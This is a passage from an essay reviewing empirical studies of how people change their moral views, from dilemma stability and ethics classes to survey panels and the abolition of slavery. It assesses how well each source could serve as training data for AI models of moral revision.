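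If researchers didn't ask for people's views beforehand, a model can't identify who changed their mind. If they didn't ask for reasons, it can't distinguish someone who reconsidered from someone who clicked carelessly. If they didn't follow up later, it can't distinguish a brief change from a lasting one.

### How often answers change by themselves

People sometimes change their answers when nothing has happened to prompt it, and we need to know how often before drawing conclusions from other changes. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people to judge six dilemmas twice, about a week apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names the second time to make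 the stories harder to recognise.

Forty-nine percent of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched sides. These reversals averaged 3.56 points, about half the scale. Reversals made up 8% of answers about killing a patient for his organs and 20% in the least stable dilemma, with the other dilemmas in between.

Some of these people may have changed their view after thinking it over, which would be no cause for concern. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of this when 241 of the participants answered a third time. They expected reasoned changes to last, but people who had switched sides between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again. Scores on a test of open-minded thinking didn't predict who would change. Sixteen percent of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about at least one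 dilemma, but they accounted for only 19% of the first round of reversals.

The first of these checks is weaker than it looks, because people who changed their answer again didn't necessarily return to their original one, and someone still working through a hard case might well change twice. The self-reports are more informative. The 288 people each gave a pair of answers to six dilemmas, making 1,728 pairs, of which about 240 were reversals. Roughly 45 of those reversals came from people who reported any reasoned change of mind, but they may have meant a different dilemma, and no one recorded their reasons.

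The correlation between people's first and second answers to the sacrificial dilemmas was 0.66. Other researchers had found similar correlations for questionnaires about moral principles and everyday moral reasoning, so answers to the dilemmas were about as steady, even though such dilemmas are supposed to be hard.

Instability matters in practice when developers train an AI system on people's choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied one proposed use of such a system, deciding who should get a scarce kidney. Participants repeatedly chose between two invented patients, who could differ in eight respects, including the years of life they would gain, their dependent children, their past violent crimes and how much they drank before diagnosis. Each session had 60 choices, six of which appeared twice in every session. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed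 the attention checks and completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks.

When people faced the same choice repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. An earlier kidney study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), used a similar method with fewer than 50 participants. In both studies, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched which patient appeared on the left, to make the repeats harder to notice.

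Keswani and colleagues then trained models to predict the choices. Small neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. A fine-tuned version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did worse than the small networks for everyone, with a 5-point gap between the two groups. For the least stable participants, models trained on one session also tended to get worse at predicting later ones.

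A current language model would surely predict better than GPT-2, but the data would be just as hard to interpret. About half the participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, or they may have worked out what mattered most to them, as people often do when they repeatedly make an unfamiliar kind of choice. A developer should ignore the later answers in the first case and prefer them in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone, however many sessions they run, because nobody recorded why people changed.

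### One case against a principle

In other experiments, researchers prompt the change of view themselves. *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision* (Horne, Powell and Hummel, 2015) uses a conflict that many people don't notice in their own moral views. Most people agree that when lives are at stake, people should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives". Almost everyone also thinks that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others.

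In the first experiment, 195 people read a series of short stories. For half of the people, the last story was the transplant case. Everyone then rated their agreement with the principle on an unmarked slider, scored from 0 to 100. Those who had just judged the transplant case agreed 0.79 standard deviations less than the others. Among the 67 people who came back six hours later, the difference was still 0.59 standard deviations.

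Participants may have based their later rating on their first, since people like to appear consistent. So in a second experiment, where 117 people completed both parts, some participants first saw the principle six hours after reading the stories. The effect was smaller but still present. If we randomly picked one of these participants who had read the transplant case and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would rate the principle higher 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

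Horne and colleagues think people noticed a conflict among their own beliefs and resolved it by weakening the principle. If so, this is narrow reflective equilibrium on a very small scale.

But the data don't record any individual's revision, because nobody rated the principle before reading the stories. The "before" rating is a different group's average. Horne and colleagues also mention that some people may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of murder. Those people would have discovered what the sentence implied and given it a lower rating without giving up anything they believed. A model trained on these ratings might learn that the transplant case makes this principle less popular, which is true but falls far short of *g*.

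In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers pairs of familiar cases in different orders, then asked them about general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who considered diverting a trolley first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who first considered pushing a man off a footbridge. The philosophers seem to have adjusted a principle to fit their judgments about cases, as Horne's participants did, but the order of the cases had helped to produce those judgments.

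That result did not hold up when Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried again with 497 philosophers and 921 academics from other fields, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after one order and 62% after the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Order still affected judgments of the cases themselves as strongly as before. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), people rated diverting the trolley 3.2 if they saw it first and 4.2 if they had already considered pushing or dropping someone in front of it, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations.

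The effect was about as strong among philosophers as among everyone else. This was true even of philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or had a stable opinion about them before the experiment. Half the participants were told to reflect, consider variants of each case, and wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other half, but order influenced them just as much.

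This is a problem for anyone who wants to use considered judgments as training data. The usual way to get them is to find careful people, give them time and ask them to think, but that made no detectable difference here. Researchers can detect order effects in a group by showing half of its members the cases in reverse order. They can't do this for one person, who can see two cases for the first time in only one order. So even a complete record of one person's judgments can't show whether order caused the change.

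### Do arguments change minds?

Experiments that show people reasons suggest that it is unusual for someone to change their moral judgment after reading an argument. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. Most kept their first choice whichever reasons they saw, and reasons for the other option changed only slightly more minds than reasons for their own. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better.

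*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019) reports a study that asked 3,001 people a similar question. The researchers wanted to avoid the few famous controversies on which people have already picked a side. Even so, many of those who kept their position became more confident in it after reading a long list of reasons for both sides.

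These are among the more useful data for training, because they record each person's view before and after, and the exact text they read in between. They also include many cases in which *V′* equals *V*, which a model needs in order to learn that most arguments should not change its view. Their weakness is that the researchers wrote the reasons, so we know what each participant read and how highly they rated it, but not what persuaded the few who switched. We also can't assume that the participants who kept their views were right to do so.

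Horne and colleagues suggest that their participants changed their views, when others don't, because people find it easier to resist outside evidence than to ignore a conflict between two things they already believe. This is plausible, and Norcross's argument about Fred's puppies relies on such a conflict. But these experiments differ in too many other ways to test the explanation, and a student who hears an argument in class may face outside evidence and a conflict between beliefs at the same time.

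### A week of class on eating meat

The best evidence that an argument like Norcross's can change people comes from *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), a study of 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, some discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the others covered charitable giving. The meat groups read an essay by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that our enjoyment of meat does not justify the suffering caused by producing it. They discussed the essay for fifty minutes and could also watch a video that included footage from factory farms.

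About a week later, 43% of students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, against 29% in the charity groups (*d* = 0.35). Campus receipts showed that, among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. The drop surprised Schwitzgebel, who had predicted no detectable change in what students bought. His two co-authors had predicted a substantial one.

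Hardly any students became vegetarian. The researchers found only two clear examples in the receipts, and one of those students had bought no meat before the class either. Most of the drop came from many students buying a little less meat. Students' stated condemnation of factory-farmed meat correlated only weakly (−0.13) with their meat purchases afterwards. A record of stated opinions alone would miss some of these changes and exaggerate others.

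We also don't know what persuaded the students. All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% under one assistant to 59% under another. Some assistants may have explained Rachels's argument better, or some may have been more likeable, so that their students wanted to agree with them. A change for the first reason would count towards revision and a change for the second towards drift, but the questionnaire can't separate them. Arguments can also backfire. Students who had just read that buying luxuries is wrong were slightly less inclined than the others to say they would avoid buying luxuries.

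A second study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), fixed several of these problems. The teaching assistants had a variety of diets, only half the groups saw the film, and the students also gave their opinions roughly five weeks before the class. Agreement rose from 37% to 54% among 730 students, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who didn't, so the footage is less likely to have caused the change. In the receipts, meat fell from 51% to 42% of the larger purchases, while a comparison group of students from outside the courses showed no change.

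In the first study, an untaught group also answered the opinion questions, but nobody answered them beforehand. In the second, students answered before and after the class, but there was no untaught group, so something else on campus could have changed their answers in those five weeks. Neither study asked students for their reasons.

Whether the change lasted is uncertain. In the first study, the drop in meat purchases showed no sign of fading over several weeks. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had planned to follow the second set of students for a year or more, but the pandemic stopped them. They describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues at Occidental College, which tracked 215 economics students for an academic year after a talk on meat, climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. The talk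 wasn't about animals, so the result may not apply to Rachels's readers. But if Ana had been one of those 215 students, a record made in the first month would have shown a change that was gone by spring.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

Rawls proposed that people should choose principles for a society as if behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would have in it. Psychologists have turned this thought experiment into an exercise. It is especially interesting for moral revision because it is designed to remove self-interest, a recognised distortion, without telling anyone what to conclude.

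In one task from *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019), people could give $200 either to a charity that would cure two people in India of blindness or to one that would cure one American. Some first imagined that they had a one in three chance of being the American and a two in three chance of being one of the Indians (Marketplace, 2020). They were more likely to choose the charity that would cure two people than those who hadn't done this exercise. The exercise also made choices more utilitarian in three other dilemmas. Huang and colleagues ruled out some alternative explanations, such as that it merely got people thinking about probabilities or about other people's perspectives.

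Self-interest was easier to see in a later experiment on who should get a ventilator when there are too few. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues ran it with 414 people and again with 1,276 (*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*). Older participants normally opposed giving priority to the young, but favoured it after imagining that they didn't know their own age.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people still stood by their choices once the veil was gone, which none of the experiments above did. Across five studies, 2,508 people played a tree-harvesting game in groups of four with unequal fields. The other three players in each group were in fact computer programs. Each person chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, either to help whoever was worst off or to maximize the group's total harvest by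 helping those with the best fields. Only some knew which field they had when they chose.

People behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often in four of the five studies. After the game, the researchers gave everyone a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The informative answers came from players whose principle had helped them in the first round but would no longer do so. Among such players in the second study who had chosen to help the worst off, 66% of the veil group kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position all along. Among those who had chosen to maximize the harvest, only 29% of the veil group kept their choice, about the same as the others, so the veil hadn't simply made people stubborn.

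This is the closest thing in the experimental literature to a record of later endorsement, and the design is clever because participants answer when they have a selfish reason to say no. Participants also explained their choices in their own words. Those behind the veil mentioned fairness more often, and people who mentioned it were more likely to stand by their choice.

"Later" here means straight after a game, though, and people explained their choices after making them, so they may have been justifying what they had already done. Nobody stated a view before going behind the veil, so we again have to infer the change from a comparison group. In a smaller fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no detectable effect. Some of the veil's influence may therefore come from phrases such as "most disadvantaged".

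Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance pushed people towards the greater total benefit in one set of experiments and towards helping the worst off in the other. Economists and philosophers have argued for decades over which of these an impartial person would choose. These results don't settle the argument, because the choices people faced in the two sets of experiments were too different. Training records need to include the actual question, the odds and the wording, because "reasoned behind a veil of ignorance" doesn't describe a prompt well enough.

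### Philosophers over the years

Experiments last hours or weeks, but the two PhilPapers surveys span eleven years. Professional philosophers gave their positions on standard questions in 2009 and 2020, and some answered both times. The questions included some in ethics, such as whether to divert the trolley and whether there are moral facts. The surveys recorded only positions, not the reasons for them, so they don't show why a philosopher changed sides. The philosopher might have met a decisive argument, moved to a department where everyone held the other view, or had a different version of the question in mind.

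The most helpful record would be a full reflective equilibrium exercise written out step by step, with the person's starting judgments, each principle they tried, each conflict, and what they gave up and why. Philosophers have recommended this method for half a century, but in practice they publish their conclusions with a tidy argument and leave out the principles that failed and the judgments they abandoned.

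*Applying Reflective Equilibrium*, by the philosopher Tanja Rechnitzer, is a rare stage-by-stage record of her own attempt to reach a defensible precautionary principle. Such records take a lot of work, since hers covers one principle and fills a book. No one seems to have published a collection of them by many different people. This is the largest gap in the data, because only this kind of record would show someone adjusting a whole set of views instead of a single answer.

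### Changing views in groups

When people reason together, they have to say their reasons aloud, so their discussions should leave better records. The most carefully organised of these discussions are deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised to find out what the public would think if it had time and information. A random sample of citizens fills in a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, spends a day or a weekend discussing the issues in moderated small groups and questioning experts, and then fills in the questionnaire again. Some polls include a control group, and researchers followed up with participants in a 2019 US poll a year later.

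That gives good data for the "before" and "after" fields, and sometimes for later endorsement. However, the only prompt it identifies is the entire weekend. A participant who changed her mind about immigration might have been swayed by a statistic in the briefing, a story over lunch or a neighbour's expression, and the questionnaire doesn't record which. Most of the questions also concern policy, where people may change their view because they learned a fact about costs, without changing their moral views.

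Joaquin Navajas and colleagues studied shorter discussions of plainly moral questions. They asked people in live audiences to judge alone how acceptable controversial acts were, then to talk in groups of three and try to agree on a single rating. Groups that agreed often included someone who was confident in a moderate view. This helps explain consensus, but a shared rating is a poor record of how anyone's view changed, because a member may, like the exhausted juror, have accepted a rating of 6 just to end the discussion.

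The largest source is a Reddit forum called Change My View, where users post an opinion, explain why they hold it and invite others to argue them out of it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a "delta" and has to explain what changed. One thread can therefore contain the person's original view and reasons, the exact argument that changed their mind, and their own account of why it did.

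No experiment provides a record nearly as detailed as this, but the setting distorts it. People who post there have volunteered to be persuaded. They may give a delta for a small concession, or out of politeness. Topics range from gun control to films, so many threads aren't about morality. Replies must challenge the poster, so the direction of change depends on who posts. When one user argued that people in rich countries have no moral justification for eating meat, commenters tried to persuade him of the view that Ana gave up. Nobody checks whether posters still hold their new views a week later.

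Researchers have mainly used the forum to study persuasion, by training models to predict which of two replies earned a delta. In the notation of *g*, such a model learns to choose the consideration *n* that will persuade a person with views *V*. It could learn to do this without being able to identify when its own view ought to change. The same data could instead be used to train a model to produce the revised view from the post and a reply, with unsuccessful replies as examples of no change. That model would still learn from whatever changed the posters' minds, including bad arguments.

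The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, uses a language model to help groups find common ground. Members write their opinions on a question. The system drafts several statements for the group, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the one with the broadest predicted support. Members criticise it, and the system writes another draft. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators more often than not, and their views tended to move closer together.

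Here a model used people's responses during deliberation to learn which wording a group will accept. A statement can get wide support because it answers everyone's objections or because it is vague enough for everyone to sign, and both kinds get high ratings. The procedure also produces written opinions, written objections and a second set of judgments, all from the same people, which are more promising material for learning how to revise moral judgments. The objections are especially valuable because members wrote them before the final statement existed, so they can't be excuses made up afterwards for accepting it.

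### Which fields are missing?

The table shows how far each source fills the five fields.

| Source | Views before | What prompted the change | Reasons given | Views after | Later endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated dilemmas | Yes | Unknown | Only whether there were any | Yes | A third answer after a week |
| Kidney choices | Yes | Unknown | Some described their strategy at the end | Yes | Repeats over up to two weeks |
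| Transplant case | No | Yes | No | Yes | After six hours |
| Order of trolley cases | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lists of reasons | Yes | Yes | Written by the researchers | Yes | No |
| Meat class, first study | Purchases only | Roughly | No | Yes | Purchases, for some weeks |
| Meat class, second study | Yes | Roughly | No | Yes | Purchases, for some weeks |
| Veil of ignorance game | No | Yes | Yes, after choosing | Yes | Straight after the game |
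| PhilPapers surveys | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deliberative polls | Yes | A day or weekend of events | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes |
| Moral debates in threes | Yes | A discussion | No | The group's rating | No |
| Change My View | Yes | Yes | Yes, after changing | Yes | No |
| Habermas Machine | Yes | Yes | Partly, as objections | Yes | No |

Nearly all records have missing or weak information about whether the change lasted and why the person changed their mind. Almost nobody went back after a year to ask whether people still held the new view, and the few who did had not recorded people's reasons for adopting it. Few records include reasons at all, and where they do, people mostly gave them after changing their minds. A reason that someone wrote down while still undecided is better evidence of what moved them, because people are good at producing respectable explanations for things they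 did for other reasons.

So these sources contain no complete records, or almost none, but a respectable number with four fields. Users of Change My View have awarded tens of thousands of deltas, and if between a tenth and a third of those concern a moral view, the forum holds several thousand usable records, perhaps as many as twenty thousand. That is a guess, and improving it would require reading a good sample of threads. The experiments add a few thousand people, most of whom didn't change their minds. For comparison, Delphi was trained on 1.7 million judgments.

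Existing kinds of study could fill the gaps by collecting more from each participant. In the second meat class, agreement rose by 17 percentage points among 730 students, a net change of about 120 people. If the students had written a few sentences about the argument before answering the second questionnaire, and answered it again a year later, the class could have produced about a hundred complete records, plus several hundred from students who heard the same argument and kept their view.

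## What do historical moral shifts record?

Moral views have changed on a far larger scale in history than in any class or experiment. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a regular opinion survey of Americans, dropped the question (Kiley and Vaisey, *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, 2020).

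Almost everyone now calls this an improvement. But the two percentages describe the country as a whole and don't show how individuals revised their views. Some Americans may have given up the old view because they came to see what was wrong with it. Others may have gone along with their neighbours, or died without changing their minds. A model that learned from the percentages alone could not distinguish between these cases.

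### Moral argument theory

Opinion on many moral issues has moved steadily in one direction for decades. Two Swedish researchers, Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling, developed moral argument theory to explain why. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, set out its four assumptions:

1. People hear arguments about moral issues in daily life.
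2. Arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mainly to conservatives.
3. People broadly agree on which kinds of argument support which opinion, even when they hold the opposite opinion themselves.
4. People are more likely to change their mind when they hear a kind of argument that matters to them.

If this is right, one side of most issues has an "argument advantage", because its supporters can use more of the arguments that everybody accepts. Supporters of same-sex marriage, for instance, appeal to fairness, while opponents appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moves more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments, according to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*.

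To measure the argument advantage, researchers ask people which kinds of argument could support each side. Suppose someone thinks harm and fairness arguments support "yes" and a liberty argument supports "no". Two of the four widely accepted kinds favour "yes" and one favours "no", so this person's score for "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The argument advantage is the average score across all participants and can range from −1 to 1.

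A simple model turns the advantage into a prediction. A share *q* of the population is liberal and the rest is conservative. In each period, everyone has a small chance *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. A liberal who disagrees with the advantaged opinion and hears an argument for it switches with probability *s*. A liberal who already holds it and hears an argument against it switches with the smaller probability (1 − *a*)*s*, where *a* is the size of the advantage. Conservatives switch with probability *s* in either direction. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *p* its share in the whole population. Then, in each period:

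change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

change in *c* = *dsq*(*l* − *c*)

### One issue worked through

The opinion that homosexuality can be justified has an argument advantage of 0.57, the largest of any issue that Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) examined in *Global directions of change in moral norms*. We can use that score as *a*, although nobody has shown that the survey scale and the model's scale match. Our example starts with 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, with 30% of each group accepting homosexuality. To keep the numbers whole, we assume that one person in ten hears an argument in each period and that *s* is 1.

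Of the 700 liberals who don't accept homosexuality, 70 hear an argument. Since 30% of the population accepts it, 21 of those arguments are in favour, and all 21 listeners switch. Of the 300 liberals who do accept it, 30 hear an argument, and 21 of those arguments are against. Only about nine of those 21 listeners (43%) switch. The number of liberals who accept homosexuality therefore grows by about 12, from 30% to 31.2% of all liberals.

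Among conservatives, 21 people switch in each direction, so their average opinion stays the same. But in the next period slightly more than 30% of the population accepts homosexuality, so conservatives hear arguments in favour slightly more often and their average opinion begins to move too. If the advantage had been 0.20, as it is for abortion, about 17 of the 21 liberals would have switched back, and the first period's gain would have been only four.

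In the model, liberals move because one side has more arguments of a kind they recognise. Conservatives also respond to arguments, but which way they move as a group depends only on how often they hear each side. By the standard of cause, the conservatives' change looks more like the effect of repetition than like revision. The arguments also stay the same throughout, so nobody in the model discovers a new one.

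### How well the theory predicts

Strimling and colleagues first tested the theory on a large scale in 2019, using 44 years of American polls on 74 issues. Opinions better supported by harm and fairness arguments became more popular among both liberals and conservatives, and the better the support, the faster they gained. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, a later American test, reports a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trend across 35 policies.

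The 2025 study extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies, using surveys that began in the 1980s. To measure argument advantage, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 965 people in the United States and Greece, and the scores were nearly identical in the two countries. The researchers had registered their main prediction in advance for 25 of the issues. The correlation between argument advantage and opinion change was 0.87 for ten issues in 50 societies and 0.54 for fifteen issues in 14 societies. With all the data it was 0.63, so argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in opinion change across issues. Opinion generally moved away from the side favoured by arguments about loyalty, authority and purity (a correlation of −0.65).

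Acceptance of homosexuality rose fastest. The odds, meaning the number of people who accept it divided by the number who don't, grew by a factor of about 1.9 per decade. At that rate, acceptance in a country that started at 30% would reach 45% after ten years and 61% after twenty.

Strimling and colleagues discuss one clear failure of the theory. Support for giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens fell, even though arguments about fairness and harm favour equal rights. They suggest that growing migration changed the situation people were judging, which the theory doesn't account for. They don't discuss a second failure in their estimates. In the 35 countries with data, people became slightly more accepting of parents beating their children, although the arguments that everyone accepts are against it.

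*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) also tested the theory, by publishing forecasts before the next General Social Survey results came out. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68% of 60 opinions, compared with 50% for guessing, but explained only 13% of the variance in the size of the changes. These figures rose to 76% and 39% when the researchers excluded 14 opinions that the George Floyd protests or the attack on the US Capitol had probably affected. They had not planned that exclusion in advance, so the first pair of figures is the fairer test.

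This is impressive for a theory that uses one number per issue, but it doesn't establish that arguments caused the trends. People rated the arguments after most of the change had happened, and they may find it easy to think of fairness arguments for the side that has been winning because they have heard those arguments more often. Older and younger participants gave almost the same ratings, which is some reassurance, but there are no ratings from 1980 to compare with.

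### Did individuals change their minds?

Moral argument theory is about people persuading each other, but these tests compare whole populations. Finding out whether individuals change requires questioning the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey studied groups of Americans who answered the General Social Survey three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. They examined 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, including many on abortion, sexual morality, race and civil liberties.

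They compared two accounts of how a person arrives at an answer. Under "active updating", people start from their previous answer and adjust it for whatever they have encountered since, so a change tends to last. Under "settled dispositions", people acquire a fixed tendency early in life, and their answers depart from it only temporarily.

The accounts make different predictions about the third answer. If people update, their second answer should be a better guide to their third than their first was. If they are settled, the first two answers should be equally good guides. The test therefore estimates how much weight each deserves:

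expected third answer = *α* + *φβ* × (second answer) + (1 − *φ*)*β* × (first answer)

Here *α* is a constant, *β* measures how predictable people are overall, and *φ* (phi) divides the weight. A *φ* of 0.5 indicates settled dispositions, and values closer to 1 indicate updating.

One survey question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all those changes were temporary or accidental, about 129 people should have repeated their new answer in the third survey, but 147 did. The difference of 18 people is less than 1% of the sample, even though this question showed more updating than three-quarters of the others.

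About 40% of the questions showed no evidence of updating. For most of the 183 questions, fewer than 1% of people seem to have changed their views lastingly, and the share was never above 5%. Gay rights was the main moral exception, since all six questions about it showed updating. Public support for legalising marijuana also grew quickly in those years, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute this mainly to cohort replacement, in which new generations with different views replace older ones while individuals change little.

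The test would miss a change in which everyone moved the same distance in the same direction, because the constant *α* would absorb it and *φ* would not reflect it. Careless answers also push *φ* towards 0.5. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, used a different statistical method that includes all three answers and can allow for a shift in the average. They analysed the three groups of respondents separately, which gave 536 datasets from the same 183 questions. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of these datasets and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Updating fitted better in every group for only three questions: whether people read a newspaper, kept a gun at home and went to bars.

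Four years is a short time to look for moral change, however. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six much longer surveys from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes and values. He found strong evidence that people change in lasting ways over their lives, although these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes much of the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. Across 609 items from seven surveys, it found that change was common but generally small.

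These findings fit moral argument theory better than they first appear to. Homosexuality, the issue with the largest argument advantage, is also the one on which American adults most clearly changed their minds. On other issues, arguments may mainly influence people under 18, whom the surveys exclude. Kiley and Vaisey found that for some questions, including whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, all signs of updating disappeared after age 30.

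### A 20-point shift in which nobody changes their mind

Cohort replacement can produce large changes quickly. Imagine a town with 1,000 adults in five generations of 200, each spanning twelve years of age. Each generation is more favourable to some practice than the one before it, and nobody changes their mind. After 24 years, the two oldest generations have died and two new ones have grown up.

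| Generation | Share in favour | Supporters at the start | Supporters 24 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 20% | 40 | – |
| 2 | 30% | 60 | – |
| 3 | 40% | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 60% | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 70% | – | 140 |
| 7 (youngest) | 80% | – | 160 |
| Whole town | | 400 (40%) | 600 (60%) |

In a second town, the same 1,000 people live through the whole period. An argument persuades 250 opponents, and 50 supporters become opponents. Support again rises from 40% to 60%, but here 300 people have changed their minds.

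A learner that sees only the totals can't tell these towns apart. The second town has 300 pairs of *V* and *V′* from which it might learn something about *g*, while the first has none. If someone in the first town published a famous pamphlet halfway through, the learner might conclude that the pamphlet changed people's views, even though its only readers were people who already agreed with it.

Surveys that record people's ages make it possible to tell the two towns apart, at least roughly. A collection of old books usually doesn't, which is a problem for models trained on historical text. Even though individuals in the first town didn't change their minds, that doesn't make the town a case of drift. The youngest generation may have formed its views by weighing arguments at fifteen or by copying friends, and the survey didn't record which.

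### The abolition of slavery

Surveys cover only the last few decades, so for the abolition of slavery, the moral change people cite most often, we depend on what people wrote down.

The arguments against slavery are old. Aristotle mentions opponents who held that slavery exists only by convention and is unjust because it rests on force. In the fourth century, the bishop Gregory of Nyssa asked what price could buy a being made in the image of God. In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, applied the golden rule, asking fellow Quakers whether they would want to be bought and sold. The Quakers' regional meeting declined to act and did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

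Public opinion in Britain then moved quickly. Campaigners founded a national committee against the slave trade in 1787, and by 1792 about 390,000 people had signed petitions to Parliament. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act to end slavery in most British colonies in 1833, a year after troops put down a large uprising of enslaved people in Jamaica. The act gave £20 million in compensation to slaveholders and none to the people they had enslaved.

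Arguments against slavery that had long failed succeeded in those years. The explanation that gives reasoning the most credit is that people gradually came to see that slavery was wrong. The philosopher Michael Huemer, a moral realist, thinks a society may need centuries of reflection to accumulate such knowledge. But the golden rule was as good an argument in 1688 as in 1788. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point about moral change generally in *Moral Progress Is Not Like STEM Progress*, published on Overcoming Bias. He says the arguments each generation cites look much like those known long before, which suggests to him that people use them to justify what they are already doing.

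A defender of reasoning can answer that new facts made the old argument persuasive. In the late 1780s, campaigners published sailors' evidence and a diagram of captives packed into a ship's hold. People who already accepted the golden rule could now see what it implied. Kumar and Campbell defend a general theory of this kind, in which better information leads people to notice and remove inconsistencies in their moral views.

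*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) argues that the evidence doesn't support such theories. Even if a country became better informed and more opposed to slavery in the same years, the people who learned the facts may not be the ones who changed their minds. Opinion could have changed first, with pamphleteers joining a cause that was already winning. Growing prosperity, pressure to conform, or something else could also have produced both changes. These objections leave open whether reasoning was important, and the paper concludes that we don't know.

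Kwame Anthony Appiah explained the abolition of slavery through honour in *The Honor Code* (2010). He noted that the arguments against slavery were familiar long before it ended, and proposed that people's sense of what brought shame on them had changed. Britons came to feel that the slave trade disgraced their country. British workers, who had never owned slaves, resented a system that treated manual labour as fit only for people without rights.

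Elizabeth Anderson and Philip Kitcher put more weight on the people who suffered. Anderson argued in 2014 that power makes people bad at noticing what they owe to those beneath them, so argument alone rarely moves them. Social movements have to pressure them through petitions, boycotts and revolts. Emancipation was also an experiment that tested the planters' predictions about what free people would do. For Kitcher, moral progress depends on including the people harmed by a practice in the conversation about it. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano, whose autobiography appeared in 1789, told British readers what they had experienced in the slave trade.

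These explanations can all be true of different people. A Quaker might have reasoned from the golden rule, a Manchester weaver might have felt insulted, and a member of Parliament might have feared the cost of another uprising. Only the Quaker clearly responded to a reason why slavery is wrong. The weaver's case is mixed, since the dignity of people who work with their hands bears on whether slavery is wrong but national pride doesn't. A signature on a petition doesn't show which of these motives the signer had.

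John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", left a better record of his change of view than most people do. He captained slave ships until 1754, and ten years later he wrote that he had felt no scruples about the trade at the time. In 1788 he published a pamphlet condemning it and expressing his shame. We therefore have his views before and after the change, and his reasons, but we don't know what prompted it or when it happened in the more than twenty years between the two accounts. It may have been his own reflection, or the abolition campaign that began in 1787.

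The timing suggests that a few people reasoned their way to opposing slavery early on. Most of the rest followed later, for a mixture of reasons. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* calls this kind of reasoning an indirect cause of progress.

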